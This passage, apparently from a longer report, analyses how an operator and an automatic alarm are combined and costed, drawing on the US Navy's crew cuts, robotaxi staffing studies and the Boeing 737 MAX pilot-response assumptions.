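The owner could also use both watchers. In a serial arrangement, the plant shuts down only if the operator and the alarm both report a fault. In a parallel arrangement, a report from either is enough. If their mistakes are independent, the serial arrangement catches 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%, of faults and shuts the plant down falsely in only 0.05% of fault-free hours. The parallel arrangement misses only 1% of faults, but it shuts the plant down falsely in almost 6% of fault-free hours.

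| | Faults missed | False alarms | Loss per hour, 1 fault in 1,000 hours | Loss per hour, 1 fault in 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 20% | 1% | $210 | $30 |
| Alarm alone | 5% | 5% | $100 | $55 |
| Both must agree | 24% | 0.05% | $240.50 | $24.50 |
| Either is enough | 1% | 5.95% | $69.40 | $60.50 |

Each combined design has the lowest expected loss of the four designs at one fault rate and the highest at the other. Requiring the human and the automatic system to agree works better when faults are rare, because most reports are then false and the agreement rule removes nearly all of them. Accepting a report from either works better when faults are common, because misses then account for more of the loss.

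The alarm alone is not the cheapest of the four designs at any fault rate. The operator alone is cheapest only when faults occur about once every 3,840 to 4,210 hours, a range in which all four designs cost almost the same.

### When both make the same mistakes

The operator and the alarm may well not be independent. If both rely on the same faulty pressure gauge, they could miss the same fault or raise the same false alarm.

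Suppose their mistakes overlap completely, so that the operator misses every fault the alarm misses, and the alarm sounds every time the operator raises a false alarm. Requiring agreement then gives the same results as the operator alone, and accepting either report gives the same results as the alarm alone. The owner has paid for two watchers and got one. Halfway between independence and complete overlap, which is what analysts call high dependence, the losses are:

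| Loss per hour | Independent | Halfway | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must agree, 1 fault in 10,000 hours | $24.50 | $27.25 | $30 |
| Either is enough, 1 fault in 1,000 hours | $69.40 | $84.70 | $100 |

When a report from either watcher is enough to act on, shared misses are the harmful kind of mistake, because the second watcher is there to catch what the first missed. When both must agree, shared false alarms are harmful, while shared misses help slightly because fewer faults are missed in total. An owner who can afford only one improvement should therefore target the kind of shared mistake that is harmful in the chosen arrangement.

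People can also create dependence by relying on the machine. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* found that people searching images for rare tumours relied too much on a computer's marks of suspicious areas. They missed 21% of the tumours when they searched first and then used the marks to confirm their answer, and 32% when they could call up the marks whenever they wanted, though these figures come from separate experiments. Asking the operator for a judgement before showing the alarm may preserve some independence, if there is time.

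### Letting the operator weigh the alarm

Both combinations treat the two reports as votes. An operator who knows how reliable the alarm is can do better by adjusting how much evidence they need. With one fault in 10,000 hours, an operator without an alarm did best to report a fault only when the evidence was at least ten times as likely during a fault as during a fault-free hour. The alarm sounds in 95% of faults and 5% of fault-free hours, so hearing it multiplies the odds of a fault by 19. Under Meyer and Kuchar's rule, the required ratio falls from 10 to about 0.5 when the alarm sounds and rises to 190 when it stays silent.

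An operator who did this perfectly would miss about 6% of faults and raise false alarms in about 0.5% of fault-free hours, assuming independence and the same bell curves as before. The loss would be about $11 an hour, less than half the loss from requiring agreement. With one fault in 1,000 hours, it would be about $37, compared with $69.40 for accepting either report.

Real operators will do worse. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people changed their thresholds in the right direction but usually not far enough. In one study, people listened for a faint sound with the help of a visual cue and mostly gave the cue too little weight. When the cue was very reliable, they seemed to pay less attention to the sound, although the sound was still the better guide.

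The possible gain also depends on how similar the person and the aid are in sensitivity (d′). Meyer and Kuchar calculate that a person and an aid with a d′ of 1 each can reach about 1.3 together, but adding a person with a d′ of 1 to an aid with a d′ of 2 raises the total only to about 2.06. If that person trusts the aid too little, the pair does worse than the aid alone. The plant's operator and alarm are closely matched, so combining them offers a large gain and little risk.

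A dairy plant provides a real example of a badly matched pair. According to *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), an alert there signals to the control room that a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. Cleaning a container that still held milk would cost 5,040 shekels, while sending someone to inspect an empty one costs 750. When the alert sounds and the operator agrees with it, the container is empty 99.997% of the time, so cleaning it immediately has an expected loss of well under one shekel. The alert is so reliable that the operator should start cleaning even if they suspect it is false, so their judgement contributes nothing to this decision.

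A person who is less sensitive than the machine can still be right to overrule it in a particular case. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) gives a hypothetical example in which a signal is 72% likely given the machine's report, but only 1% likely given the person's own observation alone. Combining the two correctly gives 8%, because the observation was far from what a signal would normally look like.

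A good combination can hide a decline in the operator's skill. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models a person and an automated checker whose evidence adds together, and examines the effect of the checker breaking down. With the plant's sensitivities and a fixed false alarm rate of 1%, the pair would miss about 1% of faults, and the operator alone would miss 20%. If lack of practice halved the evidence the operator can extract, the pair would still miss only 5%. With one fault every 14 months, the owner would be unlikely to notice the increase. If the alarm then broke down, the operator would miss 53%. The model assumes that the operator sees the checker's full reading and not just whether the alarm is on.

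### Choosing the alarm's threshold for a human monitor

Designers usually set an alarm's threshold to best balance the alarm's own misses and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, showed that this setting is not the best when a person also monitors the process. They modelled the person and the alarm as two noisy channels with partly correlated errors. In their analysis, the whole system's performance depended heavily on how the threshold interacted with the person's way of monitoring.

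The plant shows how large the difference can be. The table below assumes one fault in 10,000 hours, independent mistakes, and an operator who always misses 20% and raises false alarms in 1% of hours:

| Alarm setting | Alarm misses | Alarm sounds falsely | Loss per hour, alarm alone | Loss per hour, both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the alarm alone | 17% | 1% | $27 | $34 |
| Original | 5% | 5% | $55 | $24.50 |
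| Best with this operator confirming | 1% | 16% | $157 | $22.50 |

If an engineer optimised the alarm by itself, the operator and alarm together would do worse than the operator alone. The operator already filters out nearly all the false alarms, so the engineer should set the alarm mainly to avoid missing faults.

The bottom row is riskier than it looks. There would be almost four false alarms a day, and only about 1 alarm in 1,600 would be real. If this made the operator miss just over 22% of faults instead of 20%, the $2 advantage over the original setting would disappear. Sorkin and Woods therefore recommend choosing the threshold with the operator's workload in mind.

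*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of pilots' traffic warnings, interprets an earlier analysis as showing that a person with an alarm can outperform a person alone only if the alarm's false alarm rate is fairly low. The study adds that when hazards are rare, a low rate is harder to achieve without missing more of them. At the plant, the very sensitive setting looks good only because the calculation assumes that the operator responds to the thousandth false alarm as carefully as to the first.

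### Warning the operator or acting automatically

An alarm system that detects a fault can either warn the operator or shut the plant down. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) compares these options for a car whose driver hasn't reacted when the car in front brakes suddenly. A warning prevents an accident only if the computer detects both the danger and the driver's failure to brake, and the driver then responds in time. Automatic braking doesn't depend on the driver's response, so it prevents more accidents unless every driver responds to the warning in time.

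The computer is equally likely to intervene wrongly whether it warns the driver or brakes. A needless warning is annoying and may lead the driver to distrust the system, whereas needless braking may cause a rear-end collision. The computer can reduce such mistakes by waiting for more information, but a later warning leaves the driver less time to react. Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that safety may require letting the machine take control without the driver's permission, even in systems designed to keep people in charge.

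Suppose the plant's operator fails to stop 14% of faults after a warning, as estimated earlier, and that checking a false alarm costs $1,000 but always shows that it is false. The warning then prevents 0.95 × 0.86, or about 82%, of accidents. With one fault in 10,000 hours, the expected loss with the warning is about $68 an hour, including $50 for checks. Automatic shutdown would prevent 95% of accidents, but each false alarm would stop production. It would be cheaper than the warning only if a needless shutdown cost less than about $1,270. With one fault in 1,000 hours, this limit would be about $3,660.

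### Catastrophes

A $1 million loss once in 10,000 hours has the same expected value as a $100 loss every hour. Treating the two as equivalent is reasonable for a company with hundreds of similar plants, but not for a company that a single accident would bankrupt.

With one fault in 10,000 hours, requiring both reports to agree saves about $315,000 a year compared with accepting either report. But it misses a fault about every five years, rather than once in 114 years. Over a 20-year life, the chance of missing at least one fault is about 98% if both must agree and 16% if either is enough. An owner whose vessel could kill someone might well pay the extra $315,000 a year to accept either report.

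The owner can reflect this by giving misses extra weight. If each miss is counted at ten times its cost, an approach similar to the British rule on gross disproportion, the losses at the lower fault rate become almost the same as those in the column for one fault in 1,000 hours. Accepting either report is then the best design.

Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss decision criteria other than expected value. Decision theory has several standard ones, and they can lead to different choices. Suppose the owner knows only that the fault rate is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000:

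- Minimax chooses the design with the smallest loss in the worse case. This is accepting either report, which never costs more than $69.40 an hour.
- Minimax regret looks at how much more each design costs than the best one at each rate, and chooses the design whose largest excess is smallest. This is the alarm alone, which is never more than about $31 above the best, compared with $36 for accepting either report.
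- A fixed safety limit rules out any design that exceeds it and then chooses the cheapest of the rest. If the limit is one missed fault in 50 years and the lower fault rate is correct, only accepting either report qualifies.

Minimax regret can therefore select a design that is not the cheapest at any fault rate. The fixed limit is probably the easiest to defend in public, because the owner has to state how many accidents are acceptable, but as with Connelly's minimum standard, the outcome depends mostly on the limit chosen.

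### Faults nobody foresaw

The formula needs a rate for each fault and a miss rate for each watcher, so it can include only faults someone has thought of. Sheridan and Nadler (2006), in *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*, examined 37 failures in aviation, other transport, process plants and elsewhere. They attributed almost all of them to poor design of how people and machines worked together, rather than to random failures of either. The cases include a software failure on a Boeing 777 that nobody had anticipated and an electronics failure on an Airbus A319 that investigators couldn't reproduce.

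In 1972, the crew of a Lockheed L-1011 were busy with a faulty landing-gear light when someone accidentally switched off the autopilot's altitude hold. The aircraft descended slowly and crashed in the Florida Everglades. An estimate of expected loss based on the autopilot's failure rate and the crew's rate of missing those failures would have left out this accident, because the autopilot hadn't failed.

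A designer can calculate how common unforeseen faults would have to be to change the decision. Suppose the plant's alarm can't detect them at all, while the operator notices half of them because something smells or sounds wrong. With one fault in 1,000 hours, the alarm alone costs $110 an hour less than the operator alone if every fault is of the expected kind. The operator becomes cheaper once more than about 17% of faults are unforeseen. Nobody can measure that share in advance, but the owner of an older plant of the same type could count how many faults in its incident records the alarm would have missed completely.

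## Counting the operator's cost over the life of the system

The expected losses at the hypothetical plant do not include the cost of employing operators. If there is one fault in 10,000 hours, requiring the operator and the alarm to agree saves $30.50 an hour over using the alarm alone, or about $267,000 a year. Keeping someone on watch day and night costs about $500,000 a year. If watching for pressure faults were the operators' only job, the owner would lose about $233,000 a year by employing them.

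### What a continuous post costs

A week has 168 hours, so covering one post around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If holidays, sickness and training use up a sixth of their paid time, the owner needs about five people. Each operator costs $500,000 over five years of employment, or $100,000 a year.

Wages are the easiest part to see. GAO's *Military Personnel* (2003), an audit of four planned US Navy ships, also counts recruiting, retraining and discharging people as costs of owning a ship. *Economics of human performance and systems total ownership cost* (2012) adds the cost of putting human errors right. For a plant, the main lines are:

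| Cost line | What makes it grow | How an estimate can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Round-the-clock posts | Hours to cover, leave, sickness | Someone enters one salary per post |
| Recruitment and initial training | Staff turnover | Someone enters it once, at start-up |
| Recurrent training and simulators | Faults too rare to give practice | Another department pays |
| Maintenance shifted to others | Fewer people on site between alarms | It appears as a repair bill |
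| Errors and downtime | Misses, false alarms, slow restarts | Managers put it down to bad luck |

Turnover can change the total considerably. Suppose recruitment and initial training account for $60,000 of each person's $500,000. Over 20 years, the owner hires 20 people for the post and spends $1.2 million on recruiting and initially training them. If people leave after two and a half years instead of five, the owner hires 40 and spends $2.4 million, which adds $60,000 a year to the cost of the post.

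A simulator costs much the same however many people train on it. A $1 million simulator that lasts ten years costs $100,000 a year for a single plant, but only $10,000 a year per plant if a company shares it among ten. Bainbridge suspected that operators of the most reliable plants need the most training, so a small owner with a very reliable plant may pay the most per operator for training.

The owner also has to compare money spent now with money spent later. Over 20 years the post costs $10 million. At a discount rate of 5% a year above inflation, that is worth about $6.2 million today. The owner should pay no more than this for equipment whose only benefit is replacing the post. If wages rise 2% a year faster than prices, the limit increases to about $7.3 million.

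Designers settle most of these costs early in a project. According to Navy analyses cited by GAO, decisions made by the second formal milestone of a ship programme fix about 85% of the ship's lifetime cost, when the Navy has spent less than 10% of it. Running and supporting the ship takes about 65% of the lifetime cost, and people account for roughly half of that share. Navy specialists said that programme managers had long had an incentive to hold down the purchase price, regardless of the effect on later crew costs.

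### Whether the post pays for itself

The $267,000 saving depends on what the owner compares the operators with. Most of it would disappear if the owner raised the alarm's threshold to suit rare faults. An ideal operator, who weighed the alarm's report perfectly, would save more:

| Comparison | Saved per year | After paying for the post |
|---|---|---|
| Operator must agree with the original alarm, 1 fault in 10,000 hours | $267,000 | −$233,000 |
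| Best setting with an operator confirming, against best setting without, 1 in 10,000 | about $40,000 | −$460,000 |
| Ideal operator with the original alarm, 1 in 10,000 | $385,000 | −$115,000 |
| Ideal operator with the original alarm, 1 in 1,000 | $552,000 | +$52,000 |

Only the last arrangement pays for the post, and it needs frequent faults as well as an operator better than any in the experiments.

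The decision therefore depends on the operators' other work. Suppose they also do maintenance for which the owner would otherwise pay contractors $150,000 a year, and catch small problems that would otherwise spoil $100,000 worth of product a year. An owner who counted only the pressure faults would expect to save $233,000 a year by abolishing the post, but would actually lose $17,000 a year.

Another owner could make the opposite mistake, counting the $267,000 benefit but forgetting the wages, and might create a post only to confirm alarms. Neglecting the operator can therefore bias the answer either way, and the direction isn't obvious in advance.

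### The US Navy's smaller crews

In October 2001 the US Navy began an initiative called optimal manning to run its surface ships with fewer people. It first tried the idea on one cruiser and one destroyer, where it removed the port and starboard lookouts in ordinary conditions at sea and merged several watch duties. In 2004 it extended the changes to the other cruisers and destroyers. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2010) reports that the average destroyer went from 290 enlisted sailors in 2001 to 240 in 2009, and the average cruiser from 342 to 291.

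The Navy had studied the watch duties before changing them. It had no such support for another set of cuts, which it made by changing assumptions in the computer model that calculates how many sailors a ship needs to do its work in a standard working week. In 2002 officials lengthened that week from 67 hours to 70. They also cut the allowance for fatigue, interruptions and other delays from 20% to between 2% and 8%, and halved the allowance for fetching and returning tools and manuals. The first two changes alone would reduce the calculated number of sailors for the same amount of work by 14% to 19%.

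GAO found no analysis to justify the new figures, which were in effect the Navy's model of the operator. Navy officials said they had changed them to bring the calculated requirement down to the number of posts the Navy was already funding. They also pointed to a study of the working week, but the study covered only one ship and warned against using its findings to lengthen the week on others.

Sailors worked much longer hours than the model assumed. In GAO's interview *The Size and Composition of Navy Ship Crews* (2017), the audit's director described a 2014 Navy study that found them working about 90 hours a week, or 108 with training and administrative duties. Three people working 90 hours supply nearly as much labour as four working 70, so the smaller crews were partly making up for their reduced numbers by working longer.

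Other costs moved to different budgets. Crews told the auditors in 2010 that they could no longer get a ship ready for a major inspection without help from other ships and staff ashore. The Navy had replaced a six-month course for junior officers with computer discs to study on board, and officials said this saved about $50 million a year. Leaders on the 11 ships GAO visited said that people trained by computer arrived needing more instruction on the job, and that the smaller crews had fewer people to give it. Someone who costed the training schools and the ships separately would have recorded the saving but missed the extra work.

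By 2010 the Navy had concluded that the initiative had harmed its ships' readiness, and it began restoring crews. GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017) found that personnel spending had fallen for most classes of ship, but that increases in maintenance costs offset the savings. Navy officials attributed the increases to smaller crews, longer deployments and other factors, but GAO did not try to separate their effects.

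Pendleton (2017) went further in *Navy Readiness*, his testimony to the Senate for GAO that September. He said that ships deteriorated with fewer sailors to look after them, and that this contributed to cost increases that outweighed any savings on personnel. That is plausible, but the audit shows only that smaller crews and higher costs occurred together.

There are several other possible causes. CNA, a research organisation that advises the Navy, listed changes that the Navy made alongside the crew cuts, including merging its shore repair centres and shrinking the teams that train crews. The fleet was also used more heavily. It shrank from 333 ships in 1998 to 277 in 2017, but the Navy kept about 100 deployed overseas throughout.

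Pendleton's own figures suggest that schedules mattered. Between 2009 and 2014, average daily reports of broken or degraded equipment rose from 15.5 to 26.2 for ships based in the United States and from 13.5 to 29.2 for ships based abroad, which had less time set aside for training and maintenance. If the two groups had similar crews, crew size alone would not explain why reports rose faster for the ships based abroad. Reports also kept rising after the Navy had started adding sailors back to crews, although the effects of neglected maintenance can take years to appear.

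Inspection results are also inconclusive. Inspectors judged one of 59 cruisers and destroyers unfit for sustained combat from 2003 to 2007, and six of 26 in the next two years. GAO thought there were too few inspections each year to call this a trend, and it found no trend in serious accidents. The increase in unfit ships is larger than chance would usually produce, but it has the same possible causes as the maintenance bills.

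In 2017 two destroyers, the USS Fitzgerald and the USS John S. McCain, collided with other vessels, and 17 sailors died. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021) reports that the Navy's reviews found that overwork, fatigue and poor training contributed to the collisions. The Navy then measured how sailors actually spend their time and corrected its workload model. This raised the required crew of each destroyer by 32 sailors, about 10%, and that of one class of amphibious transport ship by 23.

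However, raising the required crew size doesn't by itself add sailors to a ship. Enlisted crews were on average 8% below the required size in October 2016 and 15% below it in September 2020. Until 2021 the Navy compared crew sizes with the number of posts it had funded rather than the number required, which made the gap look smaller.

### Forecasts for ships that didn't exist yet

While the Navy was cutting crews on existing ships, it was also designing a new destroyer, the DD(X), to need far fewer people. According to the 2003 audit, a crew of 150 instead of 365 would save about $600 million per ship over 35 years, and more than $18 billion for a class of 32, in 2002 dollars. By the same audit's estimate, cutting the 1,245-person crew of an amphibious assault ship by 25% would save nearly $1 billion.

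These figures were illustrations of what might be at stake. The DD(X) depended on immature technology for jobs such as damage control, and the Navy had already raised its crew target from 95–150 to 125–175. GAO warned that nobody knew how many of the ships the Navy would buy. The Navy built three, under the name Zumwalt, so most of the $18 billion could not have been saved even if every crew had met its target.

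The forecast is still useful for estimating the cost per sailor. Dividing $600 million by 215 sailors and 35 years gives about $80,000 per sailor per year. At that rate, the 32 sailors missing from the destroyer requirement would cost about $2.6 million a year for each ship, or $89 million over 35 years, which an estimate using the uncorrected model would have omitted.

Crew forecasts also tend to be too low. GAO noted in 2017 that crews on the Navy's newer ship classes had grown as the Navy gained experience running them. An owner offered a plant that needs no night shift might reasonably ask how many such plants still run without one after five years.

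### Smaller crews that worked

A big container ship typically sails with 20 to 25 people, so a large ship doesn't always need a large crew. Container ships don't have to fight, which makes them a poor comparison for a destroyer. The Navy's supply ships allow a closer comparison because different organisations have crewed the same vessels.

According to the 2003 audit, the Navy's older ammunition and stores ships had crews of 435 and 508 when Navy sailors ran them. After the Military Sealift Command took them over and crewed them largely with civilian mariners, they needed between 182 and 215 people. The planned replacement, the T-AKE, was to have a crew of 172, including 123 civilians.

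The ships stayed the same, so new equipment can't explain most of the difference. GAO attributes it to more experienced seamen, fewer watch duties and a different approach to maintenance and training. An experienced mariner probably costs more than a new recruit, so halving the crew may not halve personnel costs. An analysis for a planned command ship, which the Navy also cancelled, estimated that mixing civilian and military crew would cut personnel costs by nearly a third, or $2.3 billion for four ships over 40 years.

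The Sealift Command had less work for its crews and more experienced people to do it. The DD(X) designers also tried to reduce the crew's work by borrowing from commercial shipping, which used cornerless rooms that need less scrubbing and deck coverings that need no maintenance. Under optimal manning, by contrast, part of the reduction in work existed only in the model's assumptions, and that work remained after the sailors had gone. An owner who wants to run a plant without a night operator should start by listing what that operator does between alarms, then decide who or what will do each job.

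### What replaces a taxi driver

Robotaxi companies have removed the operator from the vehicle. Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2023), in *Shifting, Not Shrinking?*, criticise earlier simulations for "zeroing out" labour by counting the driver's wages as pure savings. They took 11 rides in a commercial robotaxi service, interviewed 13 specialists, and traced what had happened to each of a taxi driver's duties.

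Much of the work had moved to other people. Service technicians clean and refuel the cars, start up the software and download the data. Remote assistants answer passengers' questions and help when the software cannot determine what a car should do. Field agents go out to incidents and talk to the emergency services. Mechanics still repair the vehicles and now look after the sensors too. A later and more detailed study, *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions* (Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston, 2026), found that automating the driving reorganised jobs across the whole service, and argues that studies limited to the driving miss this.

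*Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services* (Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston, 2024) used observations, documents and 27 interviews to build cost models of a traditional taxi company and a robotaxi company. Robotaxis were cheaper to run than traditional taxis, though labour was still a significant cost. If work shifted from traditional taxis to robotaxis, the number of frontline jobs would fall by 57% to 76%, and the remaining jobs would tend to pay more.

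Burleigh (2026) reported in Fortune that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, says the company still needs technicians and operators and denies that its cars are taking people's work. Those jobs are real, but on the 2024 model's figures there would be far fewer of them than the driving jobs they replace.

Assigning more vehicles to each remote operator cuts the cost per vehicle sharply at first and then hardly at all. At the plant's price of $500,000 a year for a continuous post, remote help costs about $167,000 per car at three cars per operator, $50,000 at ten, $12,500 at 40 and $6,250 at 80. Kaplan and colleagues likewise found that costs were very sensitive to this ratio when each worker handled few vehicles, but that companies reached economies of scale fairly quickly. They therefore advise weighing any further cut in labour against its effects on passengers and workers. A company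 with 40 cars per operator can save at most another $12,500 per car each year, and a single blocked ambulance could cost it more than that.

In their model, how much each car is used and how far it drives in a year affected competitiveness most. The fleet owner still has to pay for an idle car's sensors and its share of the depot. Nunes (2021), in an older estimate that included the cost of safety oversight, also identified low use as a major obstacle. In that estimate, an automated taxi would cost between $1.42 and $2.24 a mile, which is less than a conventional taxi ($3.55) but more than a private car ($0.95).

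An attendant on board can also bring in revenue. Kaplan's dissertation, *AI Behind the Wheel*, includes a 2021 survey of 1,694 people around Washington, D.C. On average, they would pay extra for an automated service only if it came with an attendant. The questions were hypothetical, and most respondents could not yet have tried a robotaxi. In a pilot programme elsewhere, some women preferred having no driver because of past assaults. A cost model that treats staff only as an expense can't represent either preference.

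### Published returns on human-factors spending

If operators are this expensive, and their mistakes more so, early spending to fit the equipment and jobs to people ought to pay off. Supporters of such work have reported large savings. The US Army's human-factors programme, MANPRINT, reported that its work on the Comanche helicopter would avoid $3.29 billion in operating and support costs, $2.67 billion of it by reducing the number of people needed.

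The saving was a forecast for when the helicopter entered service, but the Army cancelled the Comanche in 2004. GAO repeated the figure in 2003 without saying what the human-factors work had cost, so the saving can't be converted into a rate of return. The organisation that reported the success also depended on it for its budget.

Britain's Type 23 frigates and the Dutch M-class went to sea with crews 30% to 40% smaller than the previous generation's. But these ships also had newer engines and electronics, which would have saved labour anyway, so human factors cannot account for the whole reduction. Officials working on the Navy's cancelled command ship expected the switch from steam to diesel to reduce the crew, although their programme had made very little use of human-factors methods.

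The choice of examples is also a problem. The same audit mentions aircraft cockpits, aircraft maintenance and car brake lights as successes, but no project where the effort was wasted. Suppose ten companies each spend $1 million on redesigning a control room. Two of them save $5 million each and the other eight save nothing. The ten companies together break even, but if only the two successful ones publish their results, the literature will show a return of five to one.

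Because accidents are rare, a single plant's results are even harder to interpret. If the operator watches alone and misses 20% of faults, the plant has an accident about once every six years. An owner who redesigns the display after an accident has about an 84% chance of getting through the following year without another, even if the new display is no better than the old one. The owner could easily claim that a $200,000 redesign had saved $1 million. The Navy's experience has the same weakness as evidence for larger crews, because the Navy cut crews across whole classes of ship and left no similar ships at full strength for comparison.

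The brake lights are the exception, because so many cars have them. American regulators required a third, high-mounted light on new cars from the 1986 model year, after trials in taxis and company cars suggested large reductions in rear-end crashes. When the regulator later compared cars with and without the light, it found that the light had reduced rear impacts by 8.5% in 1987 but by only 4.3% in the long run, probably because drivers had got used to it. The light is so cheap that even the smaller reduction made it worthwhile. A control-room redesign costs far more, and an owner who expected its benefit to shrink by half might not buy it.

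## Testing the operator model on real people

Boeing tested its assumptions about pilots in a simulator before the 737 MAX entered service, but they were still wrong. Two of the aircraft crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019, describes what Boeing assumed, how it tested them and what the tests left out.

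### How four assumptions produced a hazard rating

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. To counter this, Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If the angle measured by a sensor was too high, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail. Pilots could stop or reverse this with the switches on the control wheel that they normally use to trim the aircraft, which means setting the stabiliser so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling the wheel. But if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

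One faulty sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down again and again when nothing was wrong with the flight. Boeing had considered unwanted activation. Following guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), it assumed that:

1. Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counteract it with the ordinary controls, without a special procedure.
2. This would not take exceptional skill or strength.
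3. Pilots would act immediately to relieve any extra force on the controls, for example by re-trimming.
4. Pilots would follow the emergency steps they had memorised in training.

Aircraft designers rate each hazard as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. Boeing rated an MCAS fault "major" because it in effect assumed that pilots would always respond as expected, so a fault would mean extra work and some loss of control capability. On the scale that aviation regulators commonly use, a major failure may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, while a catastrophic one must be rarer than once in a billion. The assumption about pilots therefore changed the permitted failure rate by a factor of about 10,000.

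In March 2016, Boeing decided to extend what MCAS did at low speeds. Pilots assessed the hazards again in a simulator, and Boeing kept the rating.

### The symptoms missing from the simulator

For the simulator tests, Boeing's engineers moved the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the control column get heavier. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to see how pilots responded whatever the cause, so the tests didn't include the faulty sensor.

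In the air, the faulty sensor set off MCAS and also triggered other warnings. These were alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The pilots therefore had several problems and had to choose which procedure to start with, whereas those in the simulator had only one problem, with an obvious procedure for it.

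Flight recorders captured three crews dealing with the real fault. The first two flew the same aircraft on consecutive flights:

| | Lion Air, previous flight | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian Airlines 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two sensors | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
| First response | Re-trimmed | Re-trimmed | Partly re-trimmed |
| What the crew did next | Noticed the automatic trimming after several rounds and switched off the electric trim | Countered more than 20 further inputs in six minutes | Switched off the electric trim, then apparently switched it back on |
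| Outcome | Landed | Crashed, 189 dead | Crashed, 157 dead |

The NTSB found that all three crews responded differently and none matched the assumptions. The crew of Lion Air 610 re-trimmed repeatedly, as the third assumption predicted, but MCAS kept reversing the correction and they didn't fully counter its last few inputs. The Ethiopian captain first used the trim switches about 12 seconds after MCAS began to move the stabiliser, though he may have been pulling on the column before that. His crew later used the cutout switches, a central step in the memorised procedure, but by then the aircraft was so badly out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level.

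The Ethiopian crew also had information that the Lion Air crews lacked. Nine days after the first crash, the FAA had ordered that the flight manual describe the symptoms and instruct pilots to leave the electric trim off for the rest of the flight. The FAA was again relying on pilots to diagnose the fault and follow a procedure, although the procedure was now better explained.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of several alerts at once. Although the NTSB was working from preliminary accident reports, it based this finding mainly on Boeing's test records, which later evidence about the crashes couldn't change. Boeing made the same assumptions for flight controls on all its models, so the NTSB asked the FAA to have manufacturers recheck other airliners.

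The worldwide fleet was grounded for 20 months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. Boeing charged $8.3 billion for compensating airlines in its 2019 accounts alone. A test with the faulty sensor would have cost a tiny fraction of that, but would have saved the money only if Boeing had acted on a bad result.

Designers can apply this generally by simulating the cause of a fault and letting the symptoms follow. At the hypothetical plant, sounding only the pressure alarm and timing the operator's response would repeat Boeing's mistake. If the likely cause is a blocked pipe, the test should include the pump noise, odd flow readings and any other alarms the blockage would produce.

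Accident records can help designers choose which causes to simulate first. In a 2025 MIT thesis, *Human Factors Observations in Flightcrew Response to System Failure Events*, Perez Gago analysed investigators' reports from 2000 to 2024. Pilots were particularly unlikely to respond appropriately when instruments and navigation, fuel systems or automatic flight systems failed. Alert messages made little difference with these three kinds of failure, though they helped with electrical and hydraulic failures. Investigators mostly report on flights that went badly, so the thesis is a better guide to which failures confuse pilots than to how often pilots respond wrongly.

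### The four-second pilot

Boeing's assumptions came from FAA guidance. Under an FAA guide to flight testing, designers could assume that a pilot would take immediate action to relieve control forces after a failure. A 1988 FAA circular also let them assume an appropriate response if, among other conditions, they showed that the warnings and controls would minimise errors. Boeing followed the wording of the guide but had not tested the full set of warnings on which the circular's assumption depended. The FAA accepted Boeing's assessment, although its own joint study with the industry had reported in 2002 that nobody had a method for estimating the probability of human error in operating a particular system.

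The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), a trade body, set up a working group to turn the criticism into practical advice. GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023) traces the four-second pilot response time that designers had been using to FAA guidance for test pilots. The guidance told them to wait one second for recognition and up to three more for reaction before correcting a deliberate failure. An international panel of regulators found that manufacturers seemed to treat this as a prediction that an airline pilot would respond correctly within four seconds. The panel found no studies to support the times. A test pilot also knows which failure is coming and what to do about it.

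Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024), in *Human Factors Information and Processes*, a review for the FAA, looked for better numbers and found few, partly because manufacturers keep theirs secret. The ones they did find vary widely:

| Situation | Time to respond |
|---|---|
| Order from a collision-avoidance system, after 40 seconds' notice of the other aircraft | Under 2 seconds |
| Failure, as designers read the test-flight guidance | 4 seconds |
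| Alert that needs immediate action | 8 to 11 seconds |
| Autopilot levels off unexpectedly during a descent | 18 seconds on average |
| Birds disable both engines (investigators' allowance) | 35 seconds |

The range for urgent alerts comes from simulator studies of one aircraft around 1980. It consists of two or three seconds to detect the message, five or six to decide what to do, and one or two to start doing it. Deciding takes longest, and extra alerts make it harder. The 18-second average covers only the 7 of 16 pilots in that experiment who worked out what the autopilot was doing. When a display showed the conflict between the pilot's input and the automation, every pilot responded correctly.

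Replacing four seconds with ten in every calculation would therefore repeat the error. GAMA recommends that manufacturers demonstrate a realistic time for recognising and reacting to each failure, using suitable pilots in realistic conditions.

An American Act of December 2020 also requires anyone seeking approval for a new airliner to show that they have used realistic response times, based on test data, analysis or another form of technical validation. This duty may not yet apply, because under the U.S. Code it starts only on the day after the FAA issues regulations arising from an expert review. Broderick's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* reported that the FAA aimed to revise its guidance on pilot reaction times by the end of 2025.

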